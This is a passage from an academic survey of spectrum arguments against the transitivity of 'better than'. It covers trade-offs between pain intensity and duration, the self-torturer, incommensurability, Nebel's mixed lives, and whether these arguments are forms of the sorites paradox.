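He seems right about this, at least for someone who accepts the trade-off claim for the usual reason, that a slight difference in intensity matters little compared with a huge difference in duration. That reason also applies to pains near the bottom of the scale. If a long enough extension can outweigh a drop from 5 to 4.99, it is hard to see why no extension could outweigh a drop from 1.01 to 1. A defender who answers that the lowest level is special, perhaps because people stop minding a discomfort that faint, needs a separate argument for that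 view of pain.

Like the formula, any transitive ranking that satisfies the variable-step and mild-pain claims must have a special level, if intensity varies continuously and a more intense pain is always worse than a milder one of the same length. Call an intensity dangerous if some duration of it would be worse than two years of agony. Agony is dangerous, since three years of it are worse than two. By the mild-pain claim, very mild discomfort is not. A boundary must therefore lie between them, with every intensity above it dangerous and none below it. The boundary intensity cannot itself be dangerous, because by the trade-off claim a slightly lower intensity would then be dangerous too.

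So there is an exact level at which a pain could last any length of time without being worse than two years of agony, while any pain above that level would be worse if it lasted long enough. In the formula this level is 1. Most people would call a pain of intensity 1.009 very mild, but under the formula 118,098 years of it are far worse than the two years at intensity 10. A defender who wants the mild-pain claim to cover everything as faint as a hangnail can raise the boundary by changing the formula, but cannot remove it. Voorhoeve and Binmore's reply is therefore consistent, but it requires defenders of transitivity to accept a sharp boundary that few people would have expected.

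The proponents don't need steps of exactly equal size either. Suppose that Rachels's outcome A has an intensity of 26 and outcome Z an intensity of 1. Equal steps would lower the intensity by 1 each time, so the last step, from 2 to 1, would halve it, and someone might object that half is not slight. But if each pain were about 12 per cent less intense than the one before, the series would also get from 26 to 1 in 25 steps. These steps shrink too, from about 3 at the top to less than 0.2 at the bottom, but Voorhoeve and Binmore need steps that shrink towards zero before the series reaches mild discomfort. If the steps above mild discomfort have any minimum size, however small, the proponents' argument still works.

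Pummer's version assumes a finite sequence of pain intensities from torture to a hangnail, with only a slight difference between neighbours. A difference is slight if it is just barely perceptible and no greater than the difference between a hangnail and no pain at all, and this standard stays the same throughout the sequence. If torture were a thousand times as intense as a hangnail, the sequence would need at least a thousand levels. Pummer then assumes that, for any two neighbours and any duration at the higher intensity, some duration at the lower intensity is worse. With k intensities, this assumption is applied k − 1 times, and transitivity then implies that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. Because the number of comparisons is finite and fixed from the start, no infinite series can block the argument.

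### How many pains people can tell apart

Carlson's second answer applies even on the variable-step reading. The spectrum claim is about experiences that people can tell apart, so the series can go on for ever only if there are infinitely many of these between extreme pain and mild discomfort. Carlson thinks it implausible that human senses are so fine. If people can distinguish only finitely many levels, the series must end, because each step down uses up at least one. In the example with halved distances, a person who could detect only differences of 0.1 or more would notice the first six steps, which bring the intensity down to about 1.14, but not the seventh, which would lower it by only 0.07.

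Voorhoeve and Binmore could resist this by using their later account, which describes the self-torturer's pain by the proportions of time spent at each level of discomfort. Those proportions can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so a few levels could still produce infinitely many degrees of average pain.

This weakens Carlson's second answer but doesn't defeat it. To tell apart two pains that differ only in such proportions, Alice must keep a record, and smaller differences need longer records. With records of any fixed length, she could distinguish only finitely many pains. Still, the fixed-step reading is the safer repair because, unlike Carlson's answer, it doesn't rely on facts about perception.

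### Doing without the general claims

The proponents could also drop the general claims and rely on a single example. Temkin is attracted to this approach. He finds it compelling that some series of the right kind exists, even if one or more of the three claims is questionable. Carlson notes that Rachels's 1998 article can be read the same way, since the claims appear explicitly only in a 2001 article.

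The comparison with Zeno has little force against an actual list of 26 outcomes. Rachels stipulates that outcome Y is a mild pain, so the list does reach one, and the only question is whether each of the 25 steps is as slight as he says and makes things worse. The word "slightly" doesn't settle this, because Rachels gives numbers for the durations but not for the intensities. However, anyone who finds a step too large can ask for more outcomes in between, and the longer list is still finite.

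Temkin's later formulations are similarly loose. *Rethinking the Good* also contains a series of medical treatments that begins with curing one young person of a terminal illness and ends with curing a vast number of people of something like a headache. Temkin supports it with two principles. The first allows a smaller benefit for more people to be better if the number is "sufficiently" greater and the difference in benefit is not "too" great. The second rules this out in some cases where the benefits are far apart, for "virtually any" number of people. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, objects that such terms are too vague for the principles to entail a cycle. But he replaces the second principle with the claim that curing the one young person is better than saving any number of people from a headache. The first principle needs a similar repair, and a fixed limit on how much smaller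 the benefit may become at each step would provide it.

One of Temkin's arguments about risk has a similar history. He argued that if a transitive ranking lets chances of small improvements make up for risks of small losses, it must also let such chances make up for risks of huge losses. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) found the argument flawed but showed that a better proof was possible.

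Voorhoeve and Binmore's reply therefore exposes a gap in the argument as Rachels and Temkin first stated it, but its proponents can easily close that gap. The repaired premises are inconsistent with transitivity, so a defender of transitivity has to reject at least one of them. Voorhoeve took this approach in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* (2007), where he questioned the intuitions behind the argument's premises rather than its logic.

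## Which premise of the spectrum argument to reject

If the steps have a fixed minimum size, the spectrum argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep transitivity has to reject one of its other premises. Pummer reduces the dispute to four claims:

- Finite Spectrum: a finite number of slight steps leads from the intensity of torture to that of a hangnail.
- Tradeoffs: given any pain, a slightly less intense one is worse if it lasts long enough.
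- Transitivity: "better than" is transitive.
- No Hangnails for Torture: no number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

These claims cannot all be true, because the first three together imply that a long enough hangnail is worse than two years of torture, which contradicts No Hangnails.

Few people dispute Finite Spectrum. That leaves a choice between accepting that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture, denying Tradeoffs, and giving up transitivity.

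### Letting enough mild pain outweigh torture

Most people find it hard to accept that some number of years with a hangnail would be worse than two years of torture. Alastair Norcross and John Broome, whom Pummer cites, are among the philosophers who think intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. If the sequence has a thousand intensities and each step only doubles the duration, the hangnail lasts about 10³⁰¹ years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, doubts that anyone can imagine even millions of years well enough to weigh them against torture.

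Voorhoeve also doubts that an extremely long pain would all belong to one person. On David Lewis's theory of personal identity, the stages of a life belong to one person only if memory and similarities in beliefs, values and aims connect them closely enough. Lewis argued that someone who lived as long as Methuselah, and whose mind changed as ours do, would not stay the same person throughout. If so, nobody could have an ordinary self-interested concern about the whole of an extremely long pain.

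In Temkin's series of medical treatments, which involves many people, this option would also mean that curing enough headaches is better than saving a young person's life.

Temkin rejects the doubts about large numbers, and a critic of transitivity can partly avoid them by shortening the series. Handfield's version has only twelve pains. It starts with a month of excruciating torture, passes through food poisoning, flu, a migraine and a bee sting, and ends with many years of a mosquito bite. People can prefer the mosquito bite to the torture without having to grasp astronomical numbers.

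But a short series needs larger steps. Temkin suggested, by analogy with height, that seven steps might be enough. Seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man of 5 ft 2 in to a very tall one of 6 ft 4 in, and seven doublings turn one year into 128. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin gives no support for the analogy. Even if torture were only a hundred times as intense as a mosquito bite, seven equal proportional cuts would each have to reduce the pain by almost half. It is far from obvious that pain of half the intensity lasting twice as long is worse. Lengthening the series therefore makes the judgements about neighbours more secure but the judgement about the two ends less secure.

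### Denying that extra duration is always enough

Handfield suggests giving up whichever claim one is least sure of, and so rejects Tradeoffs. No Hangnails is a claim about only two things, which differ starkly. Tradeoffs is a claim about every pair of neighbours in the series, so a longer series gives it more chances to be false.

Tradeoffs would be false if each extra year of a pain added less badness than the one before, so that the total approached a limit. If two neighbouring pains both lasted long enough, the milder one would be better, because its extra length could add almost nothing. The formula that illustrated the comparison with Zeno has such a limit, but only at its lowest intensity.

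Pummer finds a limit of this kind very implausible and borrows an example from Caspar Hare to show why. Someone has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter pain | die at once | n years of pain, then die |
| Longer pain | eat a candy bar, then die | m × n years of the same pain, then die |

If badness has a limit, then for some large n, all the later years together are less bad than the candy bar is good. The gamble with the longer pain is then better, even if m is a billion. But Pummer thinks it virtually undeniable that for every n, some m would make the gamble with the shorter pain better.

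Tradeoffs would also be false if a slight difference in intensity could outweigh any difference in duration. At some point in the series, a pain would then be worse than one that was just perceptibly milder, even if the milder pain lasted a trillion times as long. Pummer thinks this looks like fanaticism about slight differences.

Breaking the steps into smaller exchanges makes Tradeoffs even harder to deny. Pummer starts with n years of pain at one intensity and replaces one per cent of that time with a much longer period at the intensity just below. Pummer then replaces another one per cent with an even longer period, and so on until none of the original pain is left. Someone who keeps transitivity but rejects Tradeoffs has to say that at least one of these exchanges does not make things worse.

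Rejecting Tradeoffs would be easier to accept if we could explain why it seems true. Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity*, the published version of the 2007 working paper, attributes this to the kind of similarity-based rule that Alice uses. Studies have found that when people choose between options that are similar on one of two dimensions, they tend to focus on the other and give it too much weight. Neighbouring pains have similar intensities and very different durations, so people probably give the difference in intensity too little weight. When they compare torture with a mosquito bite, they focus mostly on the huge difference in intensity. Other studies have found that people who evaluate painful episodes give surprisingly little weight to duration unless something draws their attention to it.

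Temkin replied by asking whether Voorhoeve, given a choice between two years of pain at −597 and four years at −596, would really take the four years. It is hard to believe that only a bias makes the shorter pain look better here. Voorhoeve answers that a series with such small steps would end in a pain that lasts longer than the age of the universe. If the duration doubled each time, it would pass that age after 33 steps, when the pain had only fallen to −564. A series of manageable length needs larger drops in intensity, and it is easier to believe that people underrate at least one of them.

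Voorhoeve concludes only that at least one of the judgements is suspect. It could be the one about the two ends, so he does not go as far as rejecting Tradeoffs. The evidence that people neglect duration even counts against No Hangnails, since duration is the only respect in which the mild pain is worse. The argument therefore weakens the case against transitivity without showing which other premise is false.

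Voorhoeve also questions how many people have the intuitions that lead to a cycle. The only relevant study he knows of, by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), concerned benefits to different numbers of people. Only a minority of respondents accepted both judgements that Temkin's series of medical treatments requires.

### Neighbours that are almost worse

Someone can deny Tradeoffs without saying that the shorter pain is worse. The two pains might be incommensurable, so that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Derek Parfit gave this answer to a similar argument about populations, and Handfield applies it to pain.

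Handfield imagines a man who compares the twelve pains in pairs. In most pairs he prefers the shorter, more intense pain, and he prefers the mosquito bite to the torture. But when he compares years of flu with a longer period of migraine, he does not know what to do and keeps whichever he already has. A small payment for switching does not change his mind, though it would if he were exactly indifferent.

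He needs at least two such gaps. Suppose the only gap were between the flu and the migraine. The migraine would be better than the sprained ankle that follows it, the ankle better than the bee sting, and the bee sting better than the mosquito bite. The mosquito bite is better than the torture, which would be better than the next pain, and so on down to the flu. By transitivity, the migraine would be better than the flu, so there would be no gap between them. A second gap elsewhere in the series would block this inference.

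This proposal does not yet explain why people overlook the gaps, or why they always mistake them for changes in the same direction. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, offer an explanation based on permissible rankings, which are rankings that it would not be unfitting to have. One pain is worse than another if every permissible ranking puts the first lower. If the rankings disagree, the two pains are incommensurable, but if nearly all of them put the first lower, it is almost worse, which people can easily mistake for worse.

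Their main example concerns populations, but they extend the idea to pains. Take four pains, from torture (1) to a hangnail (4), each milder and much longer than the one before. Each permissible ranking has a threshold of intensity, and no amount of extra time can make a pain below it as bad as one above it.

| Position of the threshold | Ranking, from worst to least bad |
|---|---|
| between 1 and 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
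| between 2 and 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| between 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |

On two of the three rankings, 2 is worse than 1. Two also make 3 worse than 2, and two make 4 worse than 3, yet all three make 1 worse than 4. Each ranking is transitive, as were the adviser's daily orders in the meeting-place example. In a series as long as Rachels's, with 26 outcomes, the threshold could lie in 25 places, and each step would make things worse on 24 of the 25 rankings. "Worse" therefore remains transitive even though "almost worse" is not.

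The thresholds bring back part of the problem with denying Tradeoffs. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that a complete and transitive ranking must have a threshold if it puts the torture below the hangnail however long the hangnail lasts. On every permissible ranking, therefore, some slight difference in intensity outweighs any difference in duration. The proposal makes this easier to accept, because nobody has to accept a particular location for the threshold.

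Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, identify a problem for appeals to incommensurability more generally. Incommensurability blocks the usual form of the argument only if it is what they call radical. Ordinarily, a large enough change settles a hard comparison. Someone torn between two careers would probably stop hesitating if the salary in one rose a hundredfold. But if enough extra time always made the milder of two neighbouring pains worse, Tradeoffs would be true. So at least one pain in the series must remain incommensurable with its milder neighbour even if the milder one lasts a trillion times as long.

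Handfield and Rabinowicz find a similar problem with the proposal that it is vague which neighbour is worse. But Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that vagueness might often be the most natural diagnosis.

### Giving up transitivity

Temkin takes this option seriously but does not assert that transitivity is false. In passages of *Rethinking the Good* that Pummer quotes, Temkin calls his earlier claims to have shown that it is false "misleading, at best". He expects that giving up transitivity would greatly disrupt practical reasoning, but he calls the hope of keeping it with little or no sacrifice "a fool's quest".

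Temkin explains how transitivity could fail by contrasting two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, the goodness of an outcome depends only on its own features, and the better of two outcomes is the one with more goodness. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome, or how much they matter, can depend on the outcome it is compared with. For example, Temkin suggests that duration counts for little when agony is compared with a mild pain.

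The Essentially Comparative View does not by itself make transitivity false. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield argues that on its most plausible interpretations, the view is only a necessary condition for a failure of transitivity. Voorhoeve gives an example in which value depends on the alternatives and remains transitive. A health service can cure one young person of a terminal illness, 10,000 people of a considerable impairment, or several billion people of a very slight one. Suppose that a claim to help counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Then it may be right to help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions, because the billions' claims do not count when a life is at stake.

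These choices look like a cycle. Voorhoeve replies that curing slight impairments when those claims count is a different outcome from curing them when they do not. Treating the two as distinct gives four outcomes in a transitive order, with the cure of slight impairments at both the top and the bottom. Temkin objects that this gives up what makes transitivity useful, the ability to compare fixed options two at a time.

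Any cycle would disappear if one divided the outcomes finely enough, so a defender of transitivity needs an independent reason for each division. The moral principle about competing claims provides that reason in the medical case. A reason is harder to find in the spectrum of pains, where only one person is involved and a hangnail hurts just as much whether or not the alternative was torture. Voorhoeve relies on the argument about bias there instead of dividing the outcomes.

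Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, goes further than Handfield and argues that cycles can arise even if values never change with the comparison. One example is Temkin's own choice of a fireplace. The gain in comfort from a basic model seemed worth $800, and the smaller gain from upgrading to a better one seemed worth another $300, yet $1,100 seemed too much to pay for any fireplace. Each option can have fixed scores for comfort and cost. The cycle arises because cost decides when the difference in cost is large, and comfort decides when it is small. This rule has the same form as Tversky's lexicographic semiorder. Muñoz treats a spectrum of populations in the same way, with average quality of life in place of cost and total well-being in place of comfort.

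The critic can therefore reject transitivity without showing that goodness depends on comparisons. Transitivity could fail because the badness of a pain consists of two numbers, its intensity and its duration, that do not combine into one. The critic then needs to justify a rule for comparing pains on both dimensions. Muñoz considers some simple rules and rejects the one that favours whichever option is better on most dimensions, because with three dimensions an option could be slightly better on two and vastly worse on the third.

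Cyclic betterness would also make it hard for judgements of value to guide choice, besides the risk of paying for trades that lead back to where one started. If each of Handfield's twelve pains is worse than some other, a person free to choose any of them has no best option. Handfield points out that someone who simply looked for an option that no other beats would have no more reason to avoid the torture than to avoid the other pains.

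### Comparing every pain with the same torture

A critic who accepts these consequences may still be unable to keep all three of the other claims. Pummer argues that those claims conflict even without transitivity.

The argument can use the earlier notion of a dangerous intensity, one at which some duration of pain would be worse than two years of torture. The intensity of torture is dangerous. If a slight reduction never makes a dangerous intensity safe, then each later intensity in the series is dangerous too, down to that of a hangnail. But No Hangnails implies that the intensity of a hangnail is not dangerous.

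Every comparison in this argument is with the same two years of torture, so nothing has to carry over from one comparison to another. In place of Tradeoffs, which compares two neighbouring pains with each other, it uses a principle that Pummer calls Tradeoffs*:

If intensity Y is slightly lower than intensity X, and some duration of pain at X is worse than a given pain A, then some duration of pain at Y is also worse than A.

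Temkin's argument relies on Tradeoffs, so Pummer needs to show that anyone who accepts Tradeoffs should also accept Tradeoffs*. People find Tradeoffs plausible because a slight difference in intensity should not outweigh every difference in duration. Pummer thinks the same reason supports Tradeoffs*. If extra duration can make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare J with K, it should also be able to do so when we compare each of them with A.

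A critic could deny this link. Suppose that torture has an intensity of 26 and a hangnail an intensity of 1. Suppose also that the longer of two pains is worse if their intensities differ by less than 10, and that the more intense one is worse otherwise. Tradeoffs is then true for neighbouring levels, but Tradeoffs* is false, because a long enough pain at 17 is worse than two years at 26, while no pain at 16 is, however long it lasts.

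Transitivity fails in this example because a very long pain at 16 is worse than a long pain at 17, which is worse than two years at 26, yet the pain at 16 is not worse than the two years at 26. Tradeoffs* excludes this pattern, so a critic may suspect that it merely restates transitivity. Pummer replies that transitivity entails the link between Tradeoffs and Tradeoffs*, but the link does not entail transitivity, since it covers only pains of nearly equal intensity. Pummer adds that the link appeals to people for a different reason, which is that one should treat like cases alike.

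A supporter of the Essentially Comparative View might not find the link appealing. Pummer answers that Temkin defends that view and still finds transitivity plausible, so the view need not make the link implausible either.

The example supports Pummer in one respect. Its failure of transitivity depends on the difference between 17 and 16. Both are far from 26, yet duration can outweigh the gap between 26 and 17 and counts for nothing against the gap between 26 and 16. The critic, however, said transitivity fails because torture and a hangnail are so different that other factors become important.

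Temkin could reply that everyone who accepts No Hangnails is in a similar position. If the series is finite, the top intensity is dangerous and the bottom one is not, then ordinary logic implies a last dangerous intensity, whether or not betterness is transitive. A defender who denies Tradeoffs has to accept that boundary too. Giving up transitivity only lets the critic say that, with enough extra time, the pain just below the boundary is still worse than the one just above it. This preserves the intuition about neighbours, but that seems a small gain for giving up something as important as transitivity.

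Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, which is not enough when there is a strong reason to accept it. This conclusion depends on finding the link more plausible than the combination of the other three claims, and Pummer acknowledges that some people may not. The argument also does not settle which of those three claims is false.

### Good lives that are worse than lives that are not good

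Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, tests the critic's judgements on lives containing both pleasure and pain. In each of the following 26 lives, the pleasure is slightly more intense than in the one before but lasts half as long, and the pain is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. The rest of each life is neutral.

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
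| A | about 100 million years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | about 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, slightly less intense than in Z | about 17 million years, slightly more intense than in Z |
| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | about 34 million years, mild |

Someone who accepts the judgements about neighbouring cases in the original series should say that each of these lives is worse than the one before. But if they also think that mild pain cannot outweigh torture, they should say that Z is better than A. Z even seems to be a good life, whereas A seems to be a bad one because mild pleasure does not make up for a year of agony.

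Nebel adds a badness principle: if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is bad. A is bad and B is worse, so B is bad. Then C is bad, and so on to Z, which was supposed to be good. The argument does not use transitivity. To avoid the conclusion, the critic must say that somewhere in the series a good life is worse than a life that is not good.

The badness principle and the matching principle about goodness follow a pattern that seems to hold for gradable adjectives in general. If one person is tall, anyone taller is also tall by the same standard. On one common theory of meaning, "tall" means having at least a certain height, which anyone taller also has. On a rival theory, being taller than someone means counting as tall in some comparison where they do not. If Sally counted as tall in a comparison where the taller Muggsy did not, Sally would also be taller than Muggsy, which is impossible.

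Temkin doubts that every adjective works like this. He thinks the criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than" may differ, because hairiness depends on the number of hairs and their distribution. A head with a bald patch might not be hairy, even if it has enough hair elsewhere to be hairier than a head that is. Nebel finds this hard to believe, since whatever makes one head hairier than another should also help to make it hairy.

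Temkin's own account of "better" also supports the principle about goodness. On that account, y is better than x if a person has most reason to prefer y. If the principle were false, a person might have reason to want x, more reason to prefer y to x, and no reason to want y. Nebel doubts that anyone could even have that combination of attitudes.

Temkin might answer that a good life is simply one that is better than a neutral life, which has no pleasure or pain. The principle about goodness would then be a special case of transitivity: if y is better than x, and x is better than the neutral life, then y is better than the neutral life. Someone who doubts transitivity could doubt this too, but would then have to explain away the evidence from language and from reasons for wanting things, neither of which depends on accepting transitivity in general.

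A more radical reply is that nothing is good or bad, and outcomes are only better or worse than one another. J. M. E. McTaggart considered a milder version, on which pleasure and pain make lives better or worse but no life is good or bad in itself. He rejected it because a life of only undeserved suffering would make the world worse, and the natural explanation is that such a life is bad.

Nebel develops a third reply, which may be the closest to Temkin's own view. Perhaps one outcome is better than another only relative to a reference point. Robert Adams used Helen Keller as an example. Before she lost her sight and hearing, there was reason to hope for her sake that she would keep them. But given the life she went on to have and what she came to care about in it, it is reasonable not to wish that her life had gone differently. If the reference point moves as one goes through the 26 lives,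 the judgements about neighbouring lives need not conflict with the judgement about A and Z.

This works only if the reference point moves. Nebel imagines someone who must decide whether to create a person with one of these lives. From that neutral standpoint, A still seems bad and Z good, and each life still seems worse than the one before. To avoid the contradiction, the critic must give up the judgements about neighbouring lives from this standpoint, and then has little reason to keep them in the original argument.

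Nebel thinks the mixed series also creates trouble for defenders who appeal to incommensurability. He proposes a stronger principle, that if two things are comparable and only one of them is bad, the bad one is worse. Suppose that A is bad and that B is either worse than A or incommensurable with it. If B were not bad, then by this principle A would be worse than B, which contradicts the supposition. So B is bad, and repeating the reasoning along the series shows that Z is bad too.

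Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings suggest a way to resist this. Suppose that a life is bad if every permissible ranking puts it below a neutral life, and good if every permissible ranking puts it above one. If the rankings place the threshold at different points in the series, A is bad and Z is good, but each life from B to Y is below the neutral life on some rankings and above it on others. So B is not bad, yet A is not worse than B, because most rankings put B lower. This keeps the original principles about goodness and badness and rejects only the stronger one. But it also makes all 24 lives between A and Z neither good, bad, nor exactly neutral, even though B is almost the same as a bad life except that its pain lasts twice as long and its pleasure half as long.

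## Whether these arguments are instances of the sorites paradox

Like the sorites, the arguments from the self-torturer's dial and the spectrum of pains lead through many small steps to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts. Thomas notes that many people first suspect that all these arguments go wrong in the same way. If they do, they don't refute transitivity. "Every turn of the dial is worth the money" would then be a tolerance principle, and most theorists of vagueness would say that it is false for at least one turn, however convincing it feels. If even one turn is not worth taking, the self-torturer's preferences do not lead all the way up the dial, so preferring 0 to 1,000 does not complete a cycle.

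This diagnosis would also save the defender some work, because theories of vagueness already have to explain why false tolerance principles look true.

### Theories of vagueness

Epistemicists think that a vague word has a precise boundary, but that nobody knows where it is. On this view, the tolerance principle is false only at that boundary. It seems true because we have no reason to think that the boundary lies at any particular grain.

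Supervaluationists think that the way people use the word "heap" leaves its boundary unsettled. They call each acceptable way of making the word precise a precisification. A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. Suppose that the smallest heap could acceptably have any number of grains from 41 to 60, which gives twenty precisifications. It is then true that 100 grains make a heap, false that 10 do, and indeterminate whether 50 do. It is also true that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, because every precisification has such a number, but there is no number of which this is true, because the number differs between precisifications. Supervaluationists accept this awkward result for every vague word.

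But they can explain why the steps are so convincing. "If 50 grains make a heap, so do 49" is false only on the precisification that makes 50 the smallest heap, so it is true on the other nineteen. Thomas calls such a sentence nearly true, and suggests that people may find it hard to tell these sentences from true ones. Reasoning from a few nearly true premises is also fairly safe, since only a long series of them can lead from a truth to a falsehood.

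Other theorists let truth come in degrees, which complicates the claim that transitivity is safe. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, shows that the validity of arguments like the spectrum argument then depends on how one states transitivity. On one strong version, "A is at least as bad as C" must be at least as true as the less true of "A is at least as bad as B" and "B is at least as bad as C". A chain of steps that are each true to degree 0.99 then supports a conclusion that is true to at least 0.99. A weaker version lets the shortfalls add up, so that after a hundred such steps the conclusion could be completely false. Knutsson tentatively finds that most versions that make the arguments valid are intuitively problematic. A defender of transitivity who relies on degrees of truth may therefore be able to keep only a weak form of it.

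None of this helps unless "better than" is vague. Silk notes in *Comparative Vagueness* that linguists often assume comparatives are not vague even when the plain adjectives are. This is plausible for "taller than", which depends on a single measurement. Thomas's counterexample is "hairier than". If both the number of hairs and their distribution matter, it may be vague how much each counts, and so vague which of two heads is hairier. Comparisons of pain with money, or of intensity with duration, could be vague in the same way. Andersson and Herlitz explain in *Value Incommensurability* that Broome takes this view of hard comparisons in general. He thinks it is indeterminate which of the ordinary rankings holds.

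### A sorites on "this turn is worth the money"

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the self-torturer faces what he calls a practical sorites, in which a person has to act one way or the other even in a borderline case. His simplest example, from Richard Tuck, is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones to guide him in the hills, before nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a pile too small to be one, so he can always put off fetching the next stone, and he never starts.

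Elson then supposes that a cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of utility. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and the shepherd loses 4 units each time because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. If he has ten hours until nightfall, he should watch television for two and a half and then work until dark, for a net gain of 140 units. Waiting is the better choice every half hour until the last moment at which he can still finish. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when that moment comes, but it does not follow that he should always wait.

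Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's case is like this. In their view, he has to decide at every step whether a small increase in pain is worth a sum of money, not just whether the pain is still bearable, and the puzzle comes from that comparison between pain and money. Elson agrees that the man isn't looking for the last bearable pain, since he should stop long before he reaches it. But a comparison can have borderline cases too, so there can be a sorites on "this turn is worth the money".

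One difference between the two cases is that the shepherd either gets his cairn or does not, so once it is too late to finish, he may as well watch television. The self-torturer wants more money and less pain, and there is no point at which either desire is satisfied or lost. If he goes too far, every further turn makes things worse.

In Elson's model, money is worth 5 units per setting, and the disvalue of the pain at a setting is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting, so it grows by a third with each turn.

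| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 75 | 74.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 80 | 99.4 | −19.4 |

The turn from 9 to 10 brings 5 units of money for 4.4 of pain, and the next turn brings 5 for 5.9, so he should stop at 10. From setting 16 onwards he would rather never have started. (The formula gives a pain cost of 1 at setting 0, where there is no pain. Subtracting 1 from every cost corrects this without changing the best setting.)

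Now suppose that the man's attitudes do not settle exactly how bad the pain is. Three acceptable ways of making them precise might give these net utilities:

| Growth in pain per turn | Setting 8 | Setting 9 | Setting 10 | Setting 11 | Setting 12 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 31.8 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 11 |
| 33.3 per cent | 30.0 | 31.7 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 28.5 | 10 |
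| 36 per cent | 28.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 9 |

The turn from 8 to 9 is worth the money in every row, and the turn from 11 to 12 in none. The rows differ on the turns in between. A supervaluationist will say that there is a best setting but that it is indeterminate which, while an epistemicist will say that one row is correct and the man does not know which. Either way, each row gives every setting a number, so his preferences are transitive however one makes them precise. Each row also contains exactly one counterexample to the principle that if one turn is worth the money, so is the next.

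Elson advises the man to stop somewhere in the borderline zone, here between settings 9 and 11. Any setting outside the zone is definitely worse than some setting in it. No setting in the zone is definitely better than another, so he should pick any one of them.

The model shows only that the case could be a sorites. Elson assumes that the man's utility at each setting is the value of the money minus the disvalue of the pain, and preferences with that structure cannot form a cycle. A critic of transitivity would reject this assumption. Elson also sets aside Quinn's original version, in which neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. That version raises a sorites about experience itself, which he thinks is a problem for every view.

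### Formal differences from the sorites

Derek Parfit thought the usual objections to the sorites were irrelevant to arguments like the spectrum argument. Each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference (if this is a heap, so is that), whereas each step in a spectrum argument supposedly leads to an outcome that is better or worse than the one before. Rachels makes essentially the same point.

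Thomas answers with a spectrum argument that certainly depends on vagueness. It uses an invented relation, in which one pleasure outdoes another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. This relation is transitive, and no pleasure outdoes itself. Suppose a series starts with one hour at intensity 100, and each later pleasure is one unit less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long. If the lowest ecstatic intensity is 90, the series runs as follows.

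| Intensity | Hours | Hours of ecstasy | Total intensity | Outdoes the one before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 99 | 2 | 2 | 198 | yes |
| … | … | … | … | yes |
| 90 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 92,160 | yes |
| 89 | 2,048 | 0 | 182,272 | no |
| 88 | 4,096 | 0 | 360,448 | yes |

All the other steps down to a barely noticeable pleasure also succeed, because neither pleasure in the pair is ecstatic and the longer one has the greater total. Only the step from 90 to 89 fails. Because "ecstatic" is vague, it is vague which step fails, and each step looks fine on its own.

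This argument is a sorites on "ecstatic" in another form. If a slight drop in intensity never turned an ecstatic pleasure into one that was not ecstatic, a longer pleasure at the next level down could always outdo the one before. If a drop did so even once, no pleasure at the lower level could outdo one at the level above, however long it lasted. The step premises of the two arguments are therefore equivalent. Since each step claims that one pleasure outdoes another, the difference that Parfit and Rachels point to cannot show that vagueness is irrelevant. Thomas uses the example only to rule out objections that would apply to every spectrum argument, and does not claim that "better" means "outdoes".

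Temkin's subtler objection is that the spectrum argument seems to move in the wrong direction for a sorites. In a sorites on "ecstatic", each pleasure is less intense than the one before, so the series at least moves towards pleasures that are not ecstatic. In the spectrum argument, each pleasure is better than the one before, yet the last is supposedly not better than the first.

Thomas replies that this assumes the pleasures keep getting better, which is the intuition that vagueness may explain away. The number of precisifications on which a pleasure is better than the first one changes gradually. Suppose that the lowest ecstatic intensity could be anything from 81 to 100. The pleasure at 95 is then better than the first on fifteen of the twenty precisifications, the one at 90 on ten, the one at 85 on five, and the one at 80 on none. So the series moves steadily from pleasures that are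 better than the first to pleasures that are not.

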